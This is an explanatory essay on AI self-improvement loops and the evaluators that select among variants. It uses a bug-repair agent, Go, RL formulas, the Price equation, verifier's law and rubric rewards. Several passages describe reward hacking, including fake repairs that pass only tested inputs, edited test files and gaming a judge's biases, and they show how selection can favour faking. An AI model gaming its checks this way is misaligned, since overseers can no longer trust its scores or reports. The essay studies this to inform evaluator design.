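# How far self-improving AI can select for capabilities its evaluators cannot measure

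## How a self-improvement loop works and who supplies its evaluator

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or its output. Most such systems today build on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. They improve by trial and selection, in a procedure called a self-improvement loop. In each round, the system produces several variants, an evaluator scores each one, and the procedure keeps or reinforces the highest-scoring variants, from which the next round starts. The evaluator can be anything that scores a variant, from a set of software tests to a person with a marking sheet, and people usually design it.

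In a self-improvement loop, "better" means only a higher score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes this in its definition of self-improvement and traces every kind of failure it describes to the loop's dependence on an evaluator.

### One loop, step by step

Suppose a small company has an agent that repairs bugs in its software. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. This program, called the harness or scaffolding, holds the model's instructions, its tools, its memory and the rule for when to stop. The company allows the agent to edit the harness. The company also has a set of 200 old bugs, each with tests that fail while the bug is there and pass once it is fixed.

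The starting version of the agent repairs 104 of the 200 bugs. It reads the records of its failures and proposes four changes to its own code. One change makes it run the tests before submitting a repair. Another shortens its memory to save money, a third adds an instruction to look for similar bugs elsewhere in the file, and the last contains a typing error and crashes. A script runs all four variants on the 200 bugs, and they repair 121, 97, 104 and 0, in that order. The script keeps the variant that repaired 121, which then writes the next four proposals. Thirty rounds later, the agent repairs 180.

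Nobody told the agent to check its work before handing it in, but the habit survived because it raised the number of bugs repaired. The instruction to look for similar bugs was dropped in the first round because following it repaired no additional bug among the 200, even though a careful programmer might well do the same. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), which describes 123 rounds of a comparable loop for robot skills, divides the work in the same way. The proposer supplies variation, and everything else (the evaluators, the rules for accepting a change, and the memory carried forward) supplies selection.

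### Outputs, weights and programs

The same procedure can act on different things, and what it acts on decides how long the gain lasts.

The simplest loop improves the model's output without changing the model. For example, the model might write twenty repairs for one bug and submit the one that passes the most tests. It might also write a draft, criticise it and revise it, as in Self-Refine, a 2023 method. Chen and colleagues count these gains as real and measurable, but the gains disappear when the task ends because the model is still the same.

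A loop can also change the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more probable, with the formal aim of maximizing the expected sum of future rewards. For a language model, the action is an answer. Suppose the model writes eight repairs for one bug, and two of them pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common form of the method, training adjusts the probability of each answer in proportion to its distance from that average, so each passing repair is reinforced with a strength of 0.75 and each failing one is discouraged with a strength of 0.25. Training reinforces all the text that led to a passing repair, including any muddled reasoning. STaR, a simpler related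 method from 2022, has the model write out its reasoning on many questions, trains it on the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and repeats. With both methods, the change stays in the weights and carries over to new tasks.

At the remaining level the agent rewrites its own program, as in the company's loop. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe this cycle for coding agents, in which the agent edits its code, runs the tests, keeps the version that passes more, and repeats. The Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines work this way. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described their predecessor, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its score on a given utility function, a formula for how well the program is doing. The newer machines use test results instead of a proof, but the older design already had an evaluator,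 because the utility function is in the machine's starting code before the first rewrite.

Changes to a harness accumulate from round to round in files that people can read. Changes to weights also persist, but as billions of altered numbers. A developer can run loops at all three levels at once and score them with the same tests.

### The evaluator and the thing it stands for

A test is code that runs a candidate program and checks whether it produces the expected result. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade an output. Developers train a reward model on human preferences or grades to predict how good an output is. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules.

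These evaluators differ in what a high score guarantees. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for sound evaluators, which never accept a wrong answer to the question they formally check. A proof checker is the standard example. They call a learned or prompted model without this guarantee a "judge". Tests fall somewhere between the two because they are exact about the cases they run but give no information about others.

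The true objective is what the designers want, and the score stands in for it. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving that objective. The company's agent would be doing this if it wrote a "repair" that returned the right answer only for the tested input, or if it edited the test files. Reward hacking is subtler when a judge gives the score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, warns that an agent can over-optimise to the judge's hidden biases, which it can do without editing any test files.

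### What people still supply

In the example, the company supplied the 200 bugs, their tests and the rule that the highest count wins. It would also decide whether to use the new version. Published systems work in much the same way, and *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. In PostTrainBench, agents choose the data and the training method for a model, but the benchmark (the standard set of tasks that measures the result) stays fixed. AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs and has found improvements to Google's computing infrastructure, uses an evaluation function that its user provides. In each case people decide what to test, how to score it and how to keep repeated scoring affordable.

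AI systems now write some of the tasks and checks used in these loops. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system that generates multi-turn training tasks and keeps only those that are valid, realistic and of the right difficulty, meaning that the model in training struggles with them but a stronger model succeeds. The original task's executable verifier still scores the answers. In *Reward Engine* (2026), an AI system builds rubric criteria and executable checks for each task, tests them on labelled cases, and freezes them before the agent works against them. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), the agent's and evaluator's instructions both change as the work goes on, but the task requirements, permissions and rules for accepting a change stay fixed. In systems like these, people write fewer of the individual checks and more of the conditions under which a check counts.

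Zhang and colleagues tested how well AI agents can build evaluators. They gave nine agents three hours each, with $100 for their own reasoning and another $100 for trial runs, to build an evaluator for coding, office work and reasoning. They then compared the evaluators' rankings of 13 models with those from 14 established benchmarks. The best evaluators put about 75% of the pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks did. Guessing would score 50%, and the ceiling is about 91% because the benchmarks disagree among themselves. A plain sample of 120 public tasks, with quotas that people had set, reached about 68%. On the same models, only four of the eight agents with complete results beat that sample by this measure, though seven did on a stricter measure that also compares the size of the scores. Each agent had a single attempt, so the ranking of the agents means little. Zhang and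 colleagues also decided what was worth measuring before the agents began, because they set agreement with existing benchmarks as the target.

Graded examples are harder to do without. A reward model needs human preferences or grades to learn from. Even the loop built by Iacob and colleagues, which replaces its own evaluator as the agents improve, adopts a new evaluator only if it does better on a fixed, held-out set of real examples with known answers.

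Chen and colleagues find that people normally audit the results and control what is deployed, though public evidence about the leading companies is thin. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this properly. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at close to twice their earlier rate. That estimate itself depends on an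 evaluator, an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real gain.

### Fixed and moving criteria

Chen and colleagues' survey mainly distinguishes two kinds of loop. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, so no fixed external reference remains. The company's loop is bounded. It would become open-ended if the agent could also rewrite the 200 bugs and the rule for winning, with no external standard for judging the new version.

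They then sort the literature along two axes. One is what the system improves, and the papers divide as follows, with the rest covering theory and safety.

| What the system improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use (outputs, harness, weight updates during use) | 393 |
| Its weights, through a separate training phase | 340 |
| Its evaluator | 318 |
| The process of AI research | 139 |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 |

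The other axis is who validates the improvement. A person may review every change, as in AI-assisted programming. Scoring may instead be automatic, while people audit the results and control deployment. In the third arrangement, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers as bounded loops with automatic scoring and human auditing.

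The 318 papers on improving evaluators need not contradict this, because a judge that learns to agree with a fixed set of human grades is itself improving against a fixed evaluator. People still supply the criteria through those grades. They can also set the criteria for a loop that runs without them. The survey describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that carried out the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no person in the loop. It nearly matched the best human entry on a public leaderboard (0.86 against 0.87), but people had set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

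The survey samples preprints, most of them from 2026. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, a single annotator made the corrections, and roughly 54 of the 379 papers in a later batch were off topic. More importantly, the survey covers the leading companies' practice only as far as they publish it, and the most advanced loops are probably at those companies. So "nearly all" describes only the open literature. Wen (2026), in a separate survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cautions that repeating an optimisation many times does not make it recursive. A process is recursive only if each gain strengthens the system's capacity to produce the next one. Wen finds that existing systems do this only in limited settings.

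### Limit and steering

If nearly every known loop depends on an evaluator that people at least partly supply, does that dependence limit what the loop can achieve, and does it let people steer the loop?

Iacob and colleagues argue that the quality of the test limits how good the agent can become. They reason that the loop keeps only variants that score higher, so once a variant passes every test, there is nothing left to select for. The test clearly limits the score, but it is less clear that it limits the agent's abilities. An agent that has come to repair 180 of 200 bugs may also have picked up abilities that none of the 200 tests measures.

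The robotics account gives mixed evidence on how well people can steer a self-improvement loop. Over its 123 rounds, the selection side of the loop rather than the proposer determined what the system learned, which suggests that whoever designs the selection has a good deal of control. But the account also reports that a strong optimiser finds the evaluator's errors before it finds how to do the task, and that a more capable proposer finds them faster. This was one loop, in a field where the evaluator is an imperfect model of the physical world, and a proof checker would leave much less room for this. Still, people who choose an evaluator also build its errors into the loop, usually without knowing what they are.

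An evaluator can limit a self-improvement loop without steering it. The loop could stop well short of what its designers hoped for and still have spent its rounds on the wrong thing. If the agent developed abilities that no one scored, the evaluator's tests would neither cap what it can do nor determine everything it learns.

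## When an evaluator cannot measure a capability, and what selection then does

Saying that an evaluator cannot measure a capability can mean that it cannot do the task itself, that it can score a result but not follow how the system reached it, or that it gives better and worse results the same score. Direct selection, in which a capability spreads because it raises the score, requires only that better results tend to score higher. It works even if the evaluator could never do the task and nobody can explain the method, but it stops when better and worse results score the same.

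### How a simple count trained expert Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The player with the higher score at the end wins. A short program can calculate the score without being able to play.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used that result to train AlphaGo. The program first learned to imitate human experts from records of their games. It then played against versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more probable. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, which it won, was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. Under AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance of a person choosing that move was about one in 10,000. Experts could not assess the move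 when it appeared, but the self-play training did not depend on their assessment because it used only the result at the end of each game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without human games or expert opinions of its moves. It started from random play, given only the rules, and later won about 60% of its games against an earlier DeepMind program that had already surpassed AlphaGo.

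Self-play also kept game results informative, because AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it and winning stayed difficult. If AlphaZero had trained against a fixed beginner, it would soon have won every game, and a win would no longer have distinguished a good version from a great one.

Even in Go, though, the result of a game doesn't measure everything a player can do, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, whatever the margin, and when it was ahead it often gave up points to make the win safer. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point in their first game. That result alone doesn't show how large a lead it could have built if the margin had counted.

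### Why better and worse results score alike

Few tasks end in a result as clear as a win or loss in Go. On most tasks, better and worse results can get the same score because every candidate gets top marks, nobody scores the quality that differs, chance variation hides the difference, the result arrives too late, or the system can fake a good result.

An evaluator is saturated when it gives every candidate top marks. The company's tests would be saturated once every version of the agent repaired all 200 bugs, but the problem begins earlier. At 180 repairs, only 20 bugs leave room for improvement, and some of those may be too hard for every version. Iacob and colleagues found this problem when they ran a long search against a fixed evaluation. Once the agents were strong enough, the candidates all looked about the same and the search stalled. Harder tasks can reveal differences again, as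 long as someone can write them and check the answers.

Harder bugs do not help with a quality that no test covers. The company's tests check whether a repair works, but not its maintainability, which is how easily another programmer can understand the code and change it later. A repair of six clear lines and a repair of sixty tangled ones both pass. Developers face a similar problem when they compare finished models. Iacob and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5 line and Anthropic's Claude as nearly tied on the standard coding benchmarks. Two harder benchmarks from 2026 rank them in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which uses rewritten tasks so that models cannot have memorised them. Claude does better on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could accept the code as well as whether it passes. Harder tests therefore did not settle which model was better, because the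 answer also depended on which quality each test measured.

Small differences can disappear in chance variation. Suppose one version of the agent repairs 90% of bugs of a certain kind and another repairs 91%. The company wants at most a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula for the number of independent trials each version needs is

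n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.09) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, the middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.01 is the difference to detect. Because the formula squares that difference, halving it quadruples the number of trials needed. The company has 200 bugs, enough to detect a rise from 90% to about 97%. Testing both versions on the same bugs reduces the number needed. If only the better version succeeds on 2% of the bugs and only the other version succeeds on 1%, about 2,350 shared bugs are enough, nearly twelve times what the company has.

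A loop can still favour the better version without statistical proof. On 200 bugs, the 91% version comes out ahead about 63% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Chance variation therefore weakens selection without removing it, and a small advantage can still build up over many rounds. But selection also favours versions that were merely lucky. If four versions are equally good and each repairs 90% of bugs on average, the best of the four will typically score about 184 out of 200 instead of 180. A script that keeps the highest score will record those four extra repairs as progress. To guard against this when their system chooses a new evaluator, Iacob and colleagues compare candidates by a lower confidence bound, a deliberately cautious estimate of accuracy, and keep the current evaluator if there is a tie. As a result, the system will also reject some small improvements that are real.

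Some results arrive too late to guide the loop. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. A loop that finishes a round every hour has to score what it can observe within that hour, so it selects for that instead. The Huxley Gödel Machine can use somewhat later results, because it scores an agent by how well all its descendants do. An edit that brings no immediate gain can survive if later versions benefit from it. But the score reflects only benefits that appear before the search ends, so the company could not use it to find out whether a repair will cause trouble next year.

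Faking differs from the other four because it can turn selection against the true objective. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, points out that two answers can earn equal rewards without being equally correct. If honest and faked repairs pass equally often, the score favours neither. But faking is often easier. Suppose 70% of honest attempts at a hard bug pass the tests, compared with 95% of fakes, which return the expected answer only for the tested input. The score then favours faking, and this advantage grows as honest repair gets harder.

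### Equal scores leave the odds unchanged

For reinforcement learning, it is possible to work out exactly what selection does to two outputs with the same score, at least in an idealised case. Developers usually want a model to score higher without moving too far from the model they started with, which already writes fluently and knows a great deal. A common objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected score:

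maximise Σ p(x) s(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

Here x is a possible output, such as a repair for a bug, and s(x) is its score. The starting model produces x with probability p₀(x), and the trained model produces it with probability p(x). The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when they are identical. β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

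The solution has been known for years, and Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive it in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they add a term λ that enforces this. They then set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

s(x) − β (log(p(x) / p₀(x)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for log p(x) gives log p₀(x) + s(x)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials turns this into

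p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(s(x)/β),

where p* is the best achievable set of probabilities and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the result for one output by the result for another removes the constant:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = (p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂)) × exp((s(x₁) − s(x₂)) / β).

If the two scores are equal, the exponential is exp(0) = 1, so training does not change the odds between the two outputs.

Suppose that for some bug the starting model writes a clear, working repair 2% of the time and a tangled, working repair 6% of the time. The other 92% of its attempts fail. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the weight of each passing repair by exp(4), or about 55. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, clear repairs make up 21%, tangled ones 62% and failures 17%. With β at 0.1, almost all the failures disappear, and the split is 25% clear to 75% tangled. Clear repairs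 are then about twelve times as common as they were at the start, although nobody scored clarity. Tangled repairs have increased by the same factor because they also pass, so they still outnumber clear ones three to one.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that those odds are the same for every value of β, so weakening the penalty further does not change them. More rounds do not help either. If developers restart the penalty from the latest model each time, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In this idealised case, a self-improvement loop could run for years without making clear repairs more common relative to tangled ones.

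This holds only if the scores are exactly equal, though. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that a linear difference in score becomes an exponential difference in probability, and they give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a score difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. If a judge gives tangled code 0.01 more than clear code, perhaps because the tangled code is longer, training will almost eliminate the clear version. A tiny accidental preference can therefore have a larger effect than a quality that people care about but forgot to score.

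The same formula applies to faking, with the pass rate in place of the score when passing is partly a matter of chance. If fakes pass 95% of the time and honest repairs 70%, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of fakes by exp(2.5), or about 12. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical model of training with unreliable checks, finds a sharp threshold when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Bad answers die out on one side of the threshold and take over completely on the other. Any such penalty prevents a complete takeover, but if it is weak, bad answers can still make up nearly all of the output. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds that the penalty cannot replace a better check, because it depends on how far the model has moved and not on which answers are correct. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the starting model rarely cheats and training moves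 it only a little.

### When training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best possible solution, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical training methods only approximate the objective behind it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens on the way when training simply pushes the expected score upwards, with no penalty. They find that the log of the odds between two outcomes changes at the rate

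p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example, the average reward at the start is 0.08, so both kinds of working repair have an advantage of 0.92. Tangled repairs have a probability of 0.06 and clear ones 0.02, and the rate is 0.06 × 0.92 − 0.02 × 0.92, or about 0.037 in favour of tangled repairs. They are ahead only because they were more common to begin with. The model produces them more often, so training reinforces them more often. The drift slows as failures disappear, since the advantage then shrinks towards zero.

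A small experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggests that whether the penalty corrects this depends on the training method. They gave a model 100 possible actions in four equal blocks and rewarded two of the blocks equally. A standard reinforcement learning method kept using both rewarded blocks with any penalty. Self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate itself after seeing a correct answer, collapsed onto one block at every penalty strength. The correct answers it was shown usually came from the block that was already more common, and each one made similar answers more likely. So a training method can make one answer more common than another even when the checker scores both equally.

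Other results make the penalty look less dependable. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the penalty can start to have a strong effect only after the probability of the best responses has fallen exponentially. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied very simple language models that could not represent the ideal solution exactly. With a weak penalty, the share of valid outputs approached 100% while their variety collapsed, from all eight random starting models. How the penalty is loosened can also matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restarting the penalty from the latest model and lowering β had equivalent effects on the reward model's score, as the formula predicts, but restarting gave a significantly better result on the true objective.

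These departures mostly favour whatever the starting model already does often, and none of them makes training favour clear code for its clarity. The known remedies change the reward so that it also depends on rarity. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good answers that the starting model seldom gives, and Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs.

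### How an unscored trait can still spread

The formula for outputs has a counterpart for loops that keep and copy whole programs. It comes from biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how a population changes from one generation to the next, and Robertson had found its central part independently in 1966 in work on dairy farming, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the Price equation is

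change in the mean trait = Cov(w, z) / mean w.

The trait z can be anything measurable about a program, and w is the number of copies the program leaves in the next round. Cov is their covariance, the mean of w × z minus the product of their means. It is positive if programs with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

A loop might start with 100 programs, 40 of which are maintainable. Each maintainable program has a z of 1 and each of the others has a z of 0, so the mean of z is 0.4. The loop runs its tests and keeps only the 50 programs that pass. These survivors have a w of 1 and the others have a w of 0, so the mean of w is 0.5. Whether maintainability becomes more or less common depends on how many of the 50 survivors are maintainable.

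| Maintainable programs among the 50 that pass | Cov(w, z) | Change in share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | +20 points | 60% |
| 20 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | none | 40% |
| 10 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | −20 points | 20% |

The tests are the same in all three rows and none of them measures maintainability, so the choice of tests alone does not determine which row results. If clear structure helps a program avoid errors, maintainable programs pass more often and their share rises. If quick patches pass more easily, the share of maintainable programs falls. This is indirect selection, in which an unscored trait becomes more or less common because it is correlated with something the score measures.

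The loop then copies each survivor once to bring the population back to 100, and every program now passes the tests. Because they all leave the same number of copies, the covariance is zero and selection on the tests stops. Maintainability stays at whatever level it had at that point, whether 60%, 40% or 20%.

The share of maintainable programs stays constant only as long as the copies are exact. The full equation has a second term for changes between parent and offspring, which *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025) sets out beside the covariance. This term matters because a self-improving agent rewrites its programs as it copies them. Suppose each round of rewriting makes 5% of the maintainable programs unmaintainable, and no unmaintainable program becomes maintainable. Starting from 60%, the share falls to about 36% after ten rounds, although every program still passes every test. With a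 test for maintainability, the evaluator could have removed the damaged programs as they appeared.

The reinforcement learning formula is a case of the Price equation. If w is exp(s/β), the equation gives the same rise in clear repairs as before, from 2% to 21%. But it only accounts for change and does not predict it. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) warns that in its most abstract form the equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. Someone still has to find out whether maintainable programs pass more often, and the answer can change as the programs change.

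### Verifier's law

If selection needs a score that separates better from worse, AI should improve fastest where such a score is easy to get. Wei calls this verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

The law starts from the observation that checking is often much easier than doing. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but can be checked in a moment. People can also prepare materials that make checking easier, such as an answer key that lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem, or good test cases that let anyone check code without reading it. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it.

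Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. His example that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, a kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on. The conditions exclude most of the ways scores can fail. Fast checks rule out late results, and ranking delays saturation. A check that tracks quality closely should leave little room for noise, unscored qualities or faking.

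That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because selection can undo it. Suppose the company tries its tests on 1,000 ordinary repairs and finds that nearly all those that pass are sound. Faked repairs may have been too rare to appear in the sample. Once the agent produces thousands of variants and keeps whatever passes, faked repairs can become more common, and the earlier measurement no longer applies to the repairs that pass.

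Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that benchmarks that don't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, which makes it difficult to compare them with easy-to-verify ones. The formulas above support the law as an account of where training gets a usable signal, but it is less convincing as a measured proportion. It also covers only tasks that someone has set and can check, not abilities that a system picks up along the way.

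### Is checking really easier than doing?

Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to build it, but any layperson can quickly check that it works. A layperson can check that photographs upload and appear, but it is much harder to find out whether the site is secure or whether its engineers will be able to change it in two years.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. People who believe checking is easier often have in mind NP, which is roughly the class of computer science problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is unsurprising that checking is easier within NP, since that is how the class is defined. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that anyone can write a program that eventually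 stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

One commenter answered that an evaluator need not handle every possible case. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches high, it is hard to measure but easy to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously stop. A self-improvement loop can also discard whatever it cannot check and generate something else.

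Other replies consider what is submitted along with the answer. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a given number is the product of exactly two primes is hard. This seems to support Wentworth, but checking becomes easy if whoever multiplied the primes also supplies them. Similarly, a program can come with a proof of its correctness that a machine can check. So how easy a task is to verify depends partly on what the evaluator requires a system to submit.

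Wentworth accepted that borderline cases are not the main problem. He replied that checking is hardest when someone is trying to get a bad answer past the check, because the check then has to withstand every possible trick. He thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. The commenter countered that a second AI system could look for the flaws. Finding a security hole may be very hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually quick. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same difference in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he proposes that one language model point out possible bugs in another's code for a person to check. Another commenter objected that confirming each reported bug does not show that there are no others. If the reviewing model misses a flaw, the person has nothing to confirm, and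 the flawed code scores as well as sound code.

In 2024 Wentworth applied the argument to household objects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which explains where he thinks he disagrees with Paul Christiano, a researcher more optimistic about delegating work to AI. Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find faults he had not noticed and that would have been worth the cost to him of fixing. Buyers do not see these faults, so manufacturers have no reason to spend money removing them. One reply reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good ideas the buyer had not known about.

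Wentworth expects the covariance to be negative or close to zero for most goods, and the reply expects it to be positive. Both could be right about different products. Hidden quality does not affect the sale directly, just as maintainability does not affect the tests. It may rise if careful manufacturers also do better on what buyers notice, and it may fall if manufacturers pay for visible features by spending less on hidden parts. Wentworth thinks the question is testable, but that testing it would take a thorough investigation of many different things.

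The commenter who praised popular products also objects that Wentworth compares making something simple with checking everything imaginable, and says the fair comparison is between making and checking things of equal complexity. This is a reasonable correction to the slogan, but in a self-improvement loop the proposals grow more complex as the system improves, while a fixed evaluator does not change.

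Sending back anything unclear is the best of these replies for a loop, since a loop can always generate another candidate. This protects against results that the evaluator recognises as doubtful, but not against results that only look sound. It can also reject good results. A reviewer who rejected every Go move that no expert could justify would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaGo's training could keep such moves because the count at the end of the game showed whether they worked. Where there is no such count, a loop that rejects whatever its evaluator cannot follow is safer, but it loses methods that are better than the evaluator can understand.

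## What tests, rubrics and reward models can register

The rules of Go include a way to score every finished game, but for most other work someone has to invent a scoring method. People who write tests choose which cases to try, and people who write rubrics choose which qualities to list. To build a reward model, developers collect people's choices between answers and fit a formula to them. Each method captures only some of what people know about good work.

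### Tests check chosen cases

Suppose one of the company's bugs is in a function that splits a restaurant bill. A programmer writes three tests: £30 among three guests, £10 among three guests (where someone has to pay the extra penny), and a bill of zero. She knows the function should also handle refunds but writes no test for them. A repair that gets every refund wrong therefore scores the same as one that gets them right.

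Combining the test results into one number loses more information. If the loop requires every test to pass, a repair that fixes two cases out of three scores zero, the same as one that crashes. If the loop counts passed tests instead, each feature's weight depends on how many tests cover it. With ten tests of rounding and one of refunds, rounding counts ten times as much, even if nobody intended that. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks have also rejected correct repairs.

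A test that rewards a correct final result also rewards any muddled reasoning that led to it, so some researchers add a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes training on mathematics problems in which a rubric penalises spurious steps that an answer key alone would not catch.

### Rubrics credit only what they list

A rubric can score work that has no single expected output, such as medical advice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge then marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer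 earns:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is the judge's mark.

Suppose a parent asks what to do because a two-year-old swallowed a button battery ten minutes ago but seems fine. One answer says to take the child to the nearest emergency department immediately, however well she seems, and not to make her vomit. Another answer runs to 600 words. It explains the danger, lists symptoms and gets to the emergency department in its last paragraph. It also claims, wrongly, that a battery is always harmless once it reaches the stomach. A short rubric with those weights might score the two answers like this:

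| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department at once | 1.0 | met | met |
| Explains that the battery can burn the gullet within hours | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Lists warning signs such as drooling | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Suggests taking the battery's packaging along | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids advising the parent to make the child vomit | 0.9 | met | met |
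| Score | 3.6 in total | 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53 | 3.6 / 3.6 = 1.00 |

The short answer helps a frightened parent more, but it earns only about half the marks because no criterion covers length, order or the truth of claims outside the list. In the idealised training described earlier, with the penalty β at 0.1, this difference in marks would multiply the odds in favour of the long answer by about 112.

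Adding up the weights also lets small merits make up for a serious omission. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the emergency department scores 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72, and beats the short answer. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed sums can be brittle in this way. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The trade-offs are then made inside the judge, where people can no longer inspect them.

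### What models learned from rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such ratings, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They trained another model on the judge's direct ratings, without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against physician-written criteria, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what this judge rates highly. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but harder to explain that way.

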